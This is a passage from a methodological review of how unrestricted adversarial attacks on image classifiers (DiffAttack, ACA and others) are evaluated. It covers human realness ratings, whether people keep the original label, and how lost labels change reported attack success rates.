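Fazlija and colleagues use an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of clean and attacked images differ by less than 0.2. An ordinary significance test would favour the attacker, because a small study might find no difference simply for lack of data. In the experiment on one colour attack, the clean photographs averaged 0.92, so the attacked images would have to average between 0.72 and 1.12, with little enough uncertainty to exclude values outside that range.

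All six attacks failed. This is strong evidence against the claim that DiffAttack and ACA produce imperceptible changes, at least for viewers who are looking for them. But the participants had just practised spotting modified images, and someone scrolling past a photograph would probably notice less. The target classifier was also a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to withstand small changes, so fooling it may require more visible changes than fooling the ordinary ResNet-50.

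The result fits the small study by Shaar and colleagues, in which people also called DiffAttack's images original much less often than clean ones. In the user study in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, people judged resemblance instead, and DiffAttack scored far higher than ACA. People can evidently see that an image is close to its original in content and still suspect that someone has altered it.

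Judging by the same study, a model can't yet replace the raters. Fazlija and colleagues also gave the images to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures. It consistently flagged the adversarial images for only four of the six attacks, so they recommend it as a preliminary check. A newer model might do better.

### Whether people would still give the same label

Ratings of realness don't settle the label. Participants might rate a convincing robin "definitely real" and an oddly coloured goldfinch "definitely modified", although only the goldfinch has kept its label. Fazlija and colleagues make the difference explicit in their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. Starting from a photograph that has one correct label and that the classifier gets right, they set three conditions:

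- People's most common label for the altered image is the same as for the original.
- The classifier gives a different label.
- People's average rating of how real the images look stays within a set tolerance.

This definition is stricter than the one by Song and colleagues, which requires neither an original image nor a classifier that was initially correct. The stricter definition excludes images made from random noise. Those images have no original label to check, so Dai and colleagues consider a clear comparison with pixel attacks impossible.

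An image can meet the label condition even if some people no longer recognize its content. If all ten people call the original a goldfinch but only six do after the attack, "goldfinch" is still the most common label and the image qualifies. The tolerance on realness applies to averages, so passing that test doesn't show that any particular image looks real enough.

*SCOOTER* tests whether images look real, but its rating task doesn't ask people to name the object. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), a paper on an older GAN attack, provides a better model for testing whether people still recognize the object. Its study used 4,800 adversarial images, half made by changing the generator's style inputs and half by changing its noise inputs. Three crowd workers chose a label for each image from a list. Their majority vote matched the true label for 98.7% of the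 style-based images and 99.7% of the noise-based ones, or 99.2% overall.

In a second experiment, workers judged whether images were real or generated. They called 70.8% of the style-based images real, compared with 74.3% of the noise-based ones and 74.7% of images that the same generator produced without an attack, so most of the doubt came from the generator rather than the attack. Realness also has to be measured separately from label preservation, because nearly all the style-based images kept their labels, yet workers judged more than a quarter of them to be generated.

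The high share of kept labels may not carry over to DiffAttack or ACA. The GAN study used only 12 classes, 10 of them kinds of scene, and people rarely confuse a bedroom with a church. ImageNet has a thousand categories, including many similar breeds of dog. A majority vote also hides individual mistakes. If workers make mistakes independently, each can be wrong about 5% of the time and the majority of three will still be right 99.2% of the time. For similar species, many workers might not know the correct label even for a clean photograph.

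### How lost labels change the success rate

An adversarial image is a valid success only if the classifier no longer gives it the original label and people still do. Suppose an attack on 1,000 photographs reports 600 successes, but people no longer give the original label to 100 of the 1,000 altered images. If all 100 are among the reported successes, only 500 successes are valid, so the success rate falls from 60% to 50%.

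The loss could be smaller. If the 100 images were spread evenly, 60 of them would be among the successes, leaving 540 valid ones, or 54%. In general, if s is the reported success rate and l is the share of images that lost their label, the valid rate is at least s − l (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of s and 1 − l. Here the limits are 50% and 60%.

The lower limit is often more realistic, because an image that no longer matches its original label tends to be reported as a successful attack. A stronger classifier may even produce more of these false successes, because it recognizes more reliably that the goldfinch has become a robin.

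Lost labels matter most when attacks have similar success rates. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ACA transfers much better than NCF. Erasing that lead would require 17.6% of ACA's images to be false successes while all of NCF's stayed valid. With the same surrogate, IDATA leads DiffAttack by only 1.8 points in the IDATA paper's comparison, so the two would be equal if IDATA had 18 more false successes per 1,000 images than DiffAttack. The results for DiffAttack and ACA don't include a measured share of lost labels, so their valid success rates are unknown.

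Measuring that share wouldn't require an unusually large study. If the true loss is 10%, a random sample of 1,000 images would estimate it to within about 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, and a sample of 100 to within about 6. Collecting three labels for each of 1,000 images would take 3,000 judgements per attack. Participants in *SCOOTER* gave 17,300 ratings to attacked images, nearly enough for six attacks.

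The answers offered to raters would matter more than the number of raters. For each image, people should be able to choose the original label, the classifier's answer, or neither. Otherwise, someone who sees a robin might choose "goldfinch" because it is the only bird on the list. The study would also need clean photographs, because people don't always agree with ImageNet's labels. If, for example, people chose the official label for 95% of the clean photographs and 88% of the attacked ones, the 7-point loss would combine the effects of regeneration and the attack. Having people label the reconstruction baseline as well would separate the two.
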